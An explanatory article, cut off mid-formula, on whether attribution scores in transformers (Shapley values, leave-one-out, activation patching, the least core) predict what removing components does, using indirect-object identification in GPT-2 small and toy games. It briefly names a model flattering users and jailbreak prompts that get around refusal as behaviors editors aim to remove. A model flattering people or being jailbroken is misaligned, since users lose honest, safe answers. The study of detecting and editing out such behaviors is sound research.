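# When high attribution scores identify the components that cause a model behavior

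## Attribution scores, removal, and the claim that connects them

An attribution method scores each internal part of a neural network by how much it contributes to a particular behavior. Researchers who want to remove a behavior, such as supplying dangerous knowledge or flattering the user, delete or retrain the parts that score highest for it. Deleting these parts relies on the causal claim that removing a high-scoring part removes the behavior, which is sometimes true and sometimes badly wrong. The phrase "this part causes the behavior" also covers several different claims, which need different evidence.

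### Components and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. On the way it keeps one long vector of numbers for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream and described it as a running sum. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. All of them take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the stream after layer ℓ as

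h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 encodes the input tokens and Attn_k is itself the sum of the outputs of the heads in layer k. The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step between layers.

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can alter separately, and its activation is the output it produces on a given input. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the network into components. Each of the five models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has between 234 and 1,188 components if they are attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are the neurons inside those blocks.

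### A behavior as a number

Much of the research on this question uses one small task, called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so they could change a name without changing anything else.

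Scoring the parts of the model requires a number that measures the behavior. The model outputs a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. Other measures of the same behavior give lower figures. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words also received some of the probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because there the right name had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

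When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, because a component that adds a fixed amount to the residual stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy is even less suitable for dividing credit among components, since it can stay flat while several of them raise the correct answer's logit, then jump when one more makes that answer the top prediction.

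A few late heads produce most of the visible effect in this task. Wang and colleagues found three "name-mover heads" (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero) that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the final position. Two other heads make the right name less likely. The full account covers 26 heads, including backup heads that copy the name only when the name movers are removed.

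### What a removal measures

Removing, or ablating, a component means overwriting its activation with a replacement value, such as zero or an average over other inputs, so that it no longer carries its normal information. The rest of the network then runs as usual with the replacement in place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published explanation methods all use this operation and differ in three choices: how they remove a part, which behavior they measure, and how they summarize the results as a score. These methods mostly score input features, such as pixels, but the same mathematics applies to any node in a computation.

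Let N be the set of all components under study. The value function v(S) is the measured strength of the behavior when only the components in S keep their normal activations and the rest have theirs replaced. So v(N) is the strength in the intact model, and v(∅) is the strength when every component in N has its activations replaced. We can define three quantities from v.

- The removal effect of a set T is D(T) = v(N) − v(N without T), the amount of behavior lost when T goes.
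- The leave-one-out score of component i is D({i}), the loss when i alone goes and everything else stays.
- The faithfulness of a set S is (v(S) − v(∅)) / (v(N) − v(∅)), the fraction of the behavior that survives when everything outside S goes.

"Faithful" has other uses in the literature. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit (a set of connected components proposed as the mechanism of a behavior) faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. They use "attribution faithfulness" for the agreement between scores and measured effects.

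GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so v has a value for each of 2^144 sets of heads, which is more than 10^43 values. An attribution method produces only 144 numbers. Whether those numbers can summarize all the values of v depends on what kind of function v is.

High attribution scores can identify the components that cause a behavior in the easiest case, where the components' contributions add. For example, three components a, b and c might contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a behavior.

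| Components removed | Behavior left | Removal effect D |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 |
| c | 8 | 2 |
| b | 7 | 3 |
| a | 5 | 5 |
| b and c | 5 | 5 |
| a and c | 3 | 7 |
| a and b | 2 | 8 |
| all three | 0 | 10 |

In a model like this, the choice among sensible scores hardly matters. The leave-one-out scores are 5, 3 and 2, and adding each component to an empty model, v({i}) − v(∅), gives the same values. So does the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every order in which the three could be added, because each component contributes the same amount whichever others are already present. For the same reason, the effect of removing any set of components is the sum of their scores. The top two, a and b, are therefore the most damaging pair to remove and the best pair to keep, and keeping them gives a faithfulness of 0.8.

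In a transformer, v is not additive, even though the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. Each output depends on the stream below it, so removing an early head changes what later heads write, and the effect of the removal includes those changes. Formal guarantees for a score concern how it divides up v and cannot make v additive.

### Noising and denoising

Zeroing a head removes all the information it carries, including information unrelated to the behavior. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. For the indirect object task, the clean prompt might be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.

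Activation patching can be done in two directions. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt and overwrites one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls, the component's clean activation was necessary to maintain the behavior. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and overwrites one component's activation with its activation from the clean run. If the behavior returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

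Their toy circuits show why. In the first, the behavior requires both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behavior, so both look important, but denoising either one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. In the second, either A or B is enough. Noising A does nothing because B is still intact, while denoising A fully restores the behavior. An experimenter who uses only noising or only denoising will therefore miss both components in one of the two circuits.

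Noising a set T measures exactly D(T), with the corrupted activations as replacement values. Denoising T differs subtly from measuring v(T). Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore "Prize", because that activation already contains the head's contribution. But if we keep the neuron and remove the head, the neuron receives a corrupted input and fails. So a late component can pass the denoising test and still be far from sufficient by itself.

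A patching result also covers only the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted sentence swaps one name for another, the experiment cannot find heads that respond the same way to any name. The logit difference can also mislead when denoising. Because the corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer, a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial repair.

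Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind causal readings of patching: the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric captures the property of interest. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the coders worked from titles and abstracts. In a smaller audit that searched the main texts, six of ten papers partly discussed their assumptions.

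### Five things "causes the behavior" can mean

T is the set of the k components with the highest scores. Someone who reports that these components cause a behavior may be making any of the following claims.

| Claim | In symbols | Does a deletion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing component i alone weakens the behavior | D({i}) > 0 | No |
| Removing the top k abolishes it | v(N without T) ≈ v(∅) | Yes |
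| The top k are the best k to remove | D(T) ≥ D(T′) for every other set T′ of size k | Only to keep the edit small |
| The top k suffice for it | v(T) ≈ v(N) | No |
| The top k serve it alone | D(T) ≈ 0 for other behaviors | Yes, at least nearly |

A leave-one-out score directly supports only a claim about whether removing that component alone weakens the behavior. When A and B can stand in for each other, each has a leave-one-out score of zero, yet removing both abolishes the behavior. Assuming that removing a high-scoring component will abolish the behavior is a more dangerous error than overlooking components like these. In the additive example, component a has the highest score by any method, but half of the behavior survives its removal.

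An explanation of a behavior needs components that are sufficient to produce it, but sufficiency is little evidence that deleting those components will remove the behavior, because a duplicate elsewhere may also produce it. In their position paper's first case study of interpretability claims that go beyond the evidence, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a researcher who patches a set of components, sees the output change, and reports having found *the* mechanism. They argue that the experiment shows only that intervening on the set is sufficient to shift the output on average, which is weaker than showing that the set is sufficient to produce the whole behavior. It does not establish that the set is necessary, or that no other pathway would do as well. Such overstatement seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about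 half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

Joshi and colleagues also set a stricter bar for necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda do. They treat it as a counterfactual claim about a particular input: this output would have been different without these components. That claim requires a model of what stays fixed. The stricter bar matters less to an editor deciding whether to delete components, who needs to know the average effect of removal, which noising estimates directly. The warning about other pathways still applies in full, and so does a warning about scope, because an edit has to hold on untested prompts. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. An experiment that changes refusal by overwriting activations supports a statement about the tested conditions, but not a prediction about new jailbreaks, which are prompts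 written to get around refusal.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that top-scored components can be crucial to a behavior without being sufficient for it. The paper traces how four models process the distinction between living and non-living things, and it scores edges, the connections between components. Replacing the 20 highest-scored edges with their corrupted activations pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, although the sets of edges that sufficed for the behavior were often large and spread out. This is good evidence that removing the top 20 nearly abolishes the behavior on the test prompts. Finding out whether a different 20, or fewer, would have done the same requires a separate search. Covert and colleagues treat finding the best set to remove and finding the best set to keep as two optimization problems, neither of which amounts to sorting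 components by score.

Components whose removal abolishes a behavior may also serve other behaviors. Removing almost any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare removing a circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and makeup. To measure necessity, they subtract the accuracy left after removing the circuit from the accuracy left after removing the random set, then divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. By this measure, most of their circuits of heads and MLP blocks were necessary for their tasks, which included addition, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification. They then removed each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. With one of their two attribution methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing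 another task's circuit. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more selective, since removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy far more than removing those of any other task.

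## What the attribution axioms guarantee about removal

Designers of attribution methods often defend them by citing axioms, which are general conditions they think any fair score should meet. Four common axioms concern the value function v. Gradient methods, which score a component by how steeply the output responds to it, usually add two more axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance. In the table, φ_i is the score of component i, and f is the function that turns the scored activations into the model's output.

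| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, or completeness | The scores add up to the whole behavior | Σ φ_i = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Null player | A component that never changes anything scores zero | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ_i = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable components score the same | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φ_i = φ_j |
| Linearity | The scores for a sum of two behaviors are the sums of the scores | φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w) |
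| Sensitivity | If only one component differs from its replacement value, and the output changes as a result, that component has a nonzero score | If x and x′ differ only in i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φ_i ≠ 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φ_i(f) = φ_i(g) |

### The Shapley value

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, credit Lloyd Shapley with proving in 1953 that only one formula satisfies efficiency, the null-player axiom, symmetry and linearity together:

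φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of components, and the sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of the n! orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The leave-one-out score is the marginal contribution for which S contains every other component, and its weight is 1/n. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effect of removing a head from the intact model therefore has a weight of only 1/144 in the average. Half of the weight falls on models that are missing more than half of their heads. Verdinelli and Wasserman object to this kind of averaging in statistical models because most subsets of the features predict badly, and it is unclear why a measure of importance should depend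 on them.

Linearity forces this averaging. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that without linearity, one could give every null player zero and split the total equally among the rest. They quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

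Efficiency makes the scores sum to the effect of removing the whole set N, D(N) = v(N) − v(∅). The axioms don't determine the effect of removing a smaller set, as Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits show. One circuit needs both A and B to produce the behavior, and the other needs only one of them. In both circuits, symmetry makes the scores equal and efficiency makes them sum to 1 (for a behavior of strength 1), so each component scores 0.5. However, removing A alone eliminates the behavior in the first circuit and has no effect in the second.

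The difference between these two value functions is a function w that equals 1 when exactly one of the two components is present and 0 otherwise. Both components have a Shapley value of zero under w. By linearity, adding any multiple t·w to any value function leaves every score unchanged but lowers the leave-one-out effect of each of the two components by t. So if v can be any function, a full list of Shapley values is compatible with any leave-one-out effect for a given component. With n components, v has 2^n − 1 free values once v(∅) is set to zero, and the scores fix only n combinations of them.

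### Five components, two routes

A slightly larger example shows that a ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose a behavior occurs with strength 1 if components A1 and A2 are both present, or if B1, B2 and B3 are all present.

A1 makes a difference only when A2 is present and at least one B is missing. Seven sets S meet this condition: A2 alone (weight 1/20), A2 with one B (three sets, weight 1/30 each) and A2 with two Bs (three sets, weight 1/20 each). The Shapley value of A1 is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30, and A2 has the same value. B1 makes a difference only when B2 and B3 are present and at least one A is missing, so its value is 1/30 + 2/20 = 0.133, and B2 and B3 have the same value. The five scores sum to 1, as the efficiency axiom requires. Every leave-one-out score is zero because removing any single component leaves one route intact.

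| Components removed | Summed Shapley values | Summed leave-one-out scores | Removal effect D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, B2 and B3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and B1 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, A2 and B1 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the two top-scored components leaves the behavior intact, although their scores add up to 60% of it. Removing any A together with any B abolishes the behavior. Six of the ten possible pairs combine an A with a B, so removing two components at random would succeed 60% of the time, while removing the top two would always fail. Leave-one-out scores don't show which pair to remove either, because all five components score zero.

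Writing v as a sum over groups shows why. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) uses a decomposition called Harsanyi dividends, which exists for every value function with v(∅) = 0. The dividend d(G) is the value a group G produces when all its members are present, beyond what the smaller groups inside it already produce. In the example, {A1, A2} has a dividend of 1, {B1, B2, B3} has a dividend of 1, and the group of all five has a dividend of −1, because having both routes is no better than having one. All other dividends are zero.

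Removing a set T destroys the dividend of every group that has at least one member in T. The Shapley value, by contrast, splits each dividend equally among the group's members. So for each group G, the three quantities count d(G) with different weights:

- D(T) counts it once if T contains any member of G.
- The summed Shapley values of T count it in proportion to the share of G's members that are in T.
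- The summed leave-one-out scores of T count it once for every member of G that is in T.

For A1 and B1, the removal effect is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while the Shapley values sum to 1/2 + 1/3 − 2/5 = 0.43. They differ because removing any one member of a group eliminates the group's whole dividend, but each member's Shapley value includes only its share of that dividend.

### The exact condition for an all-or-nothing behavior

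When a behavior is either present or absent, there is an exact rule for which removals abolish it. Call a set of components sufficient if the behavior occurs when only those components keep their normal activations, and minimal sufficient if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. Suppose also that adding a component never stops the behavior. Then a set is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient set. After the removal of T, the behavior survives exactly when some minimal sufficient set lies wholly outside T. It follows that

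removing T abolishes the behavior if and only if T contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set.

In the five-component example, the minimal sufficient sets are {A1, A2} and {B1, B2, B3}, so a successful removal must include at least one A and at least one B.

Under this rule, a component has a nonzero leave-one-out score only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. Its Shapley value is positive if it belongs to at least one of these sets and zero if it belongs to none. A positive Shapley value therefore identifies a component that plays some part in producing the behavior, which is useful for narrowing a search. It cannot show which components to combine, because that depends on which sufficient sets they share.

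The assumption that adding a component never stops the behavior can fail in a language model. For example, GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely. Half of the rule still holds without the assumption, because removing any T that shares a component with every minimal sufficient set still stops the behavior. But other removals may stop it too, for example by taking out a component that had been counteracting a suppressing head.

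Huang and Marques-Silva rely on the same relation for a classifier's input features in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Each contrastive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, and vice versa. Fixing more features never breaks a guarantee in their setting, so they do not need a separate assumption.

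### When scores do bound removal effects

If the value function is additive, as in the earlier example of a, b and c, scores predict the effects of removal exactly. For two broader classes of value function, scores only bound those effects. A value function is supermodular if a component's marginal contribution never shrinks as other components are added, which makes the components complements. It is submodular if that contribution never grows, which makes them substitutes.

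| Shape of v | What holds for every set T | What a high Shapley total for T implies |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Σ leave-one-out = D(T) = Σ Shapley | Exactly that much loss |
| Supermodular (complements) | Σ Shapley ≤ D(T) ≤ Σ leave-one-out | At least that much loss |
| Submodular (substitutes) | Σ leave-one-out ≤ D(T) ≤ Σ Shapley | At most that much loss |
| Any other shape | Either inequality can fail in either direction | Nothing by itself |

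The proof for complements has two parts. For the upper bound, we remove the members of T one at a time. Each removal reduces v by that component's marginal contribution to a model that may already lack some others. Because v is supermodular, this reduction is at most the component's leave-one-out score, which is its marginal contribution to the intact model. Adding up the steps gives D(T) ≤ Σ leave-one-out.

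For the lower bound, let U be the set of components that stay, and build the full model by adding all the components in some order. Each member of U contributes at least as much when members of T may already be present as it would if only the earlier members of U were. Without T, the contributions of U would sum to v(U), taking v(∅) as zero, so with T they sum to at least v(U) in every order, and therefore on average. By efficiency, the average contributions of T sum to at most v(N) − v(U), which is D(T).

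If v is submodular, then −v is supermodular. Swapping v for −v changes the sign of all three quantities, so both inequalities reverse.

Game theorists describe the lower bound using the core, the set of score lists that sum to v(N) and give every group S at least v(S). For such a sum, giving the remaining components at least v(U) is the same as giving T at most D(T), so a list that sums to v(N) is in the core exactly when no group's total score exceeds the effect of removing that group. Delbianco and Tohmé restate Shapley's 1971 result that the Shapley value of a supermodular game lies in the core. In such a game, component i's score in the core can range from v({i}), its effect alone, to its leave-one-out score.

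The guarantee comes from how the components interact in v. Efficiency supplies one step of the proof, but the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms for substitutes, where the bounds are reversed. The risk in an edit is that removing the chosen components reduces the behavior too little. With complements, the loss is at least the Shapley total, so an editor can rely on a high total. With substitutes, the loss is at most the Shapley total and at least the leave-one-out total, which may be zero. The backup heads of GPT-2 small are substitutes for its name movers, so a high Shapley total for the name movers would not show that removing them is enough. The five-component example fits neither class, since A1 and A2 are complements while the A route and the B route are substitutes, and it violates both inequalities.

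The size of the error has a simple form when components interact only in pairs, meaning that every dividend for a group of three or more is zero. It follows from a theorem of Delbianco and Tohmé that

D(T) = Σ Shapley values in T + ½ c(T),

where c(T) is the sum of the dividends of all pairs with one member in T and the other outside it. A pair wholly inside T causes no error, since both halves of its dividend leave together. For a pair that straddles the boundary, the removal destroys the full dividend while the Shapley value counts half of it. Some pairs can then be substitutes without spoiling the floor, as long as c(T) is not negative for any T.

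Real models do not reliably fall into a convenient class. Delbianco and Tohmé examined two economic models, taking v(S) to be the variance of the predictions when only the features in S vary. For a model of mobile phone prices, v was supermodular, but a popular summary that averages the absolute values of Shapley scores still fell outside the core. It gave too little credit to ratings, storage and battery as a group, and so overstated the loss from removing the other features. For a model that forecasts retail orders from 15 features, they computed v for all 32,768 sets and found that the core was empty. Every list of 15 scores that sums to the total for that model, including the Shapley values, therefore overstates the effect of removing at least one set of features.

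### Three negative results and their conditions

The best-known impossibility theorem in this area concerns small changes to an input, not removals. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear, in a narrower sense than the axiom in the table above, if each feature in a model that is a sum of single-feature functions gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, and SHAP, the most popular version of Shapley values for input features, meet both conditions.

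A user of these scores wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take values beyond that small interval, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on values outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include every function that behaves in a chosen way inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition for ordinary choices of behavior.

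Under these conditions, no test based on the scores beats random guessing, so specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response of a given kind when it exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence, each for the worst-case model. The bound holds because, for any score and any behavior inside the interval, some model has both. One can construct it by shaping the function outside the interval to produce that score.

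An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why this does not transfer directly to removal. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a score of 2. f peaks at x = 1, so any change to x would lower the output, although the positive score might suggest increasing x. The score does exactly predict the effect of removal, since replacing x with random draws would lower the output by 2 on average. With only one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the removal effect. Scores and removal effects can differ only when there are at least two features or components, as they do when one adds multiples of w.

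These constructions are worst cases, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients could predict the response to small changes. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. They recommend querying the model directly instead. They calculate that if the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a 5% change, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Measuring a removal takes far fewer evaluations, because once an editor has chosen a set T and a replacement value, finding D(T) takes one extra run of the model per test prompt.

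*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any list of scores α_i, however obtained, could match the effects of all possible removals. The deletion error for a set S is the gap between D(S) and the sum of the scores in S, and the insertion error is the gap between v(S) and that same sum. The paper adds up each error over all subsets of d features. It proves some of its results and extrapolates others.

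| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| For a product of d yes-or-no features, a linear program gives a lower bound on total deletion error | Proved |
| For the same product, some list of scores has a total insertion error of at most 1 | Proved |
| For a sum of two overlapping products, a linear program gives a lower bound on total insertion error | Proved |
| The two lower bounds grow exponentially with d | Conjectured, from curves fitted to d = 2 to 20 |
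| One score per group, with at most one group for each term, gives zero error of both kinds | Proved, for polynomials |

Total deletion error grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of subsets it is summed over. For a product of 20 features, the fitted curve puts the lowest achievable total error at about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets. That is an average error of 0.18 on a behavior of strength 1, which is large enough to mislead someone editing the model but does not make the scores worthless. Shapley values do considerably worse, with an average error of about 0.5, because they give each feature a score of 1/20 even though removing any one feature eliminates the whole behavior.

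Insertion error is a poor measure of how well scores predict the effects of edits. For the product, the list that achieves a total insertion error of at most 1 gives every feature a score of zero, even though every feature is essential. Those scores are accurate for almost all insertions, because the product stays at zero until the last feature is added, but they are wrong for every removal.

The paper's zero-error result for groups shows that sums of scores can predict the effects of removal if the scores belong to the right groups. The five-component example fits this result, since three dividends (1 for the A group, 1 for the B group and −1 for all five together) correctly predict all 32 possible removals. Interaction indices, which score pairs or larger groups, are an attempt to provide such scores.

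The third negative result is that ranking features by the absolute size of their Shapley values can put an irrelevant feature first. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no abductive explanation, and therefore in no contrastive one. Such a feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. For any number of features from four upward, they construct yes-or-no classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

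Their smallest example has four features. The classifier outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. It stays 0 if only the fourth feature changes, but changing any one of the first three flips it. Fixing the first three at 1 therefore guarantees the output, and no minimal change that flips it includes the fourth. Yet the fourth feature's Shapley value is 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 of each of the other three.

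The result depends on how v is defined. Here, v(S) is the classifier's average output when the features in S are fixed and the others vary uniformly. Fixing the fourth feature at 1 raises that average for many choices of S, because the output can be 1 only if the fourth feature is 1. The score correctly reflects this, but the question about relevance was whether the prediction is certain. If v(S) were instead 1 when S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the fourth feature would be a null player and would have to score zero. The example is best read as a warning to choose a value function that measures what the editor wants to change. It does not show that the Shapley formula misorders components under every value function.

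The misranking also occurs outside artificial examples. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the same two researchers, Huang and Marques-Silva, looked for inputs on which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. They found 151 among the 768 possible inputs to one published decision tree and 82 among the 486 inputs to another. For classifiers built from five public datasets, the proportion ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. They could compute exact Shapley values because these models are tiny compared with a language model.

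### Dividing credit and predicting removal

A defender of Shapley values can accept all these results and reply that Shapley designed the formula to divide credit, not to predict the effect of removing a part. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the axioms were written for players in a cooperative game. They also quote other statisticians' view that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only several definitions with different tradeoffs. Huang and Marques-Silva report a similar objection to their own work, that Shapley values might be measuring something other than relevance. They answer that people read the scores as measures of influence and so will examine the wrong features.

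Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley values with an example that shows how strong the defense can be. When the output is the product of d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d, even if one feature's value is far larger than the rest. Equal credit seems right because replacing any one feature with its average makes the product zero. But that replacement changes the output by f(x), so the scores underestimate the effect of removing a feature by a factor of d.

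The defense therefore works, but under it an editor can't infer from a score what removing a component would do. People do make that inference in high-stakes settings. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer drug trials, in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The axioms do not support that conclusion, because it is a claim about what would happen if the rule were dropped.

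Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a version of the leave-one-out score because it has a clear meaning, the rise in prediction error when a feature is dropped. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. Their measure compares the best possible predictions with and without the feature, which in practice means refitting the model, whereas removing a component leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Their measure also has the usual problem with duplicate features. If the outcome depends on one feature with strength β² and the data contain d identical copies of it, each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of β²/d, so with 100 copies both scores make a decisive feature look negligible.

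### The least core

Since the core contains exactly the score lists that never overstate a removal, it is natural to ask for the nearest thing when the core is empty. The least core is the set of score lists that sum to v(N) and give every group S at least v(S) − ε, for the smallest ε that makes this possible. Call that smallest value ε*. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, propose the least core as an alternative to the Shapley value for image classifiers. A short step in one of their proofs yields its promise about removal. Writing x(T) for the summed scores of T, and applying the condition to the components that stay,

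x(T) ≤ D(T) + ε*.

So removing T loses at least x(T) − ε*. Because this is only a lower bound on the loss, a low score does not guarantee that removing T is harmless. A high score is informative only to the extent that it exceeds ε*.

In the five-component example, ε* is 0.5, because the A and B groups must each have a total score of at least 1 − ε and their combined total is 1. Every list in the least core therefore gives each group 0.5, divided among its members in any way that avoids negative scores. Removing any set whose scores sum to more than 0.5 must then cause some loss, which is total loss if the behavior is all-or-nothing. The Shapley value lacks this guarantee, since removing A1 and A2 loses nothing despite their total of 0.60. The improvement is modest, though, because Shapley values satisfy an inequality of the same form with 0.6 in place of 0.5.

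How the scores divide within each group also matters. If A1 and B1 each get 0.5 and the others get zero, the top two components are A1 and B1, so the guarantee applies and removing them abolishes the behavior. If the members of each group share equally, each A gets 0.25 and each B gets 0.167. The top two are then A1 and A2, and removing them does nothing, as with the Shapley value. The usual rule for choosing one list of scores picks the list with the smallest sum of squares, which is the one with equal shares.

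Nagarajan and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a feature helps in partial images but hurts in the complete one. They trained a classifier on pictures of dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog and to 30% of the cats. On cat images, the marker raised the cat score when little else was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. For most of the 100 images tested, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

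They found the same pattern in natural photographs. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to an already informative part of the image lowered the logit for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60 and its least-core score was 0.85, which was closer to the measured effect but still positive. They had selected regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so these cases show that the gap exists but are little evidence of how common it is.

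*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an artificial example. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and together they earn a bonus of 60. Two distractors contribute 5 each, but if either is present, the bonus is lost. Removing both distractors therefore raises the total, v, from 50 to 100.

| Measure | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Both together |
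|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Least core, as a standard solver returned it | 5 | −25 | −20 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Actual removal effect | 5 | 5 | −50 |

Only the least core gives the pair a negative total. That total is −20, the highest its guarantee allows, since ε* is 30 and −50 + 30 = −20. The sign is correct, but the size is off by the full 30. The least core does not determine the scores of the individual distractors, which depend on the rule for choosing a list of scores.

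The least core is also hard to compute because it involves one condition for every subset of components. Researchers usually sample the subsets, and Kera and colleagues found that sampling made harmful players harder to identify even when useful ones remained easy to find. A more basic obstacle for an editor is that the guarantee about a set T holds only if the calculation included the condition for the components that stay. That condition contains v(N without T), and measuring that value requires removing T, which gives D(T) directly.

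## Choosing what a removed component is replaced with

The quantity v(N without T) is undefined until the experimenter chooses what the removed components output instead. Even omitting an output from the residual stream is equivalent to setting it to zero. Each replacement value defines a different v, so two people who choose different values can remove the same heads from the same model on the same prompts and get different rankings without either making a mistake.

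The product of two inputs is enough to show this. Let f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives input i the score

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

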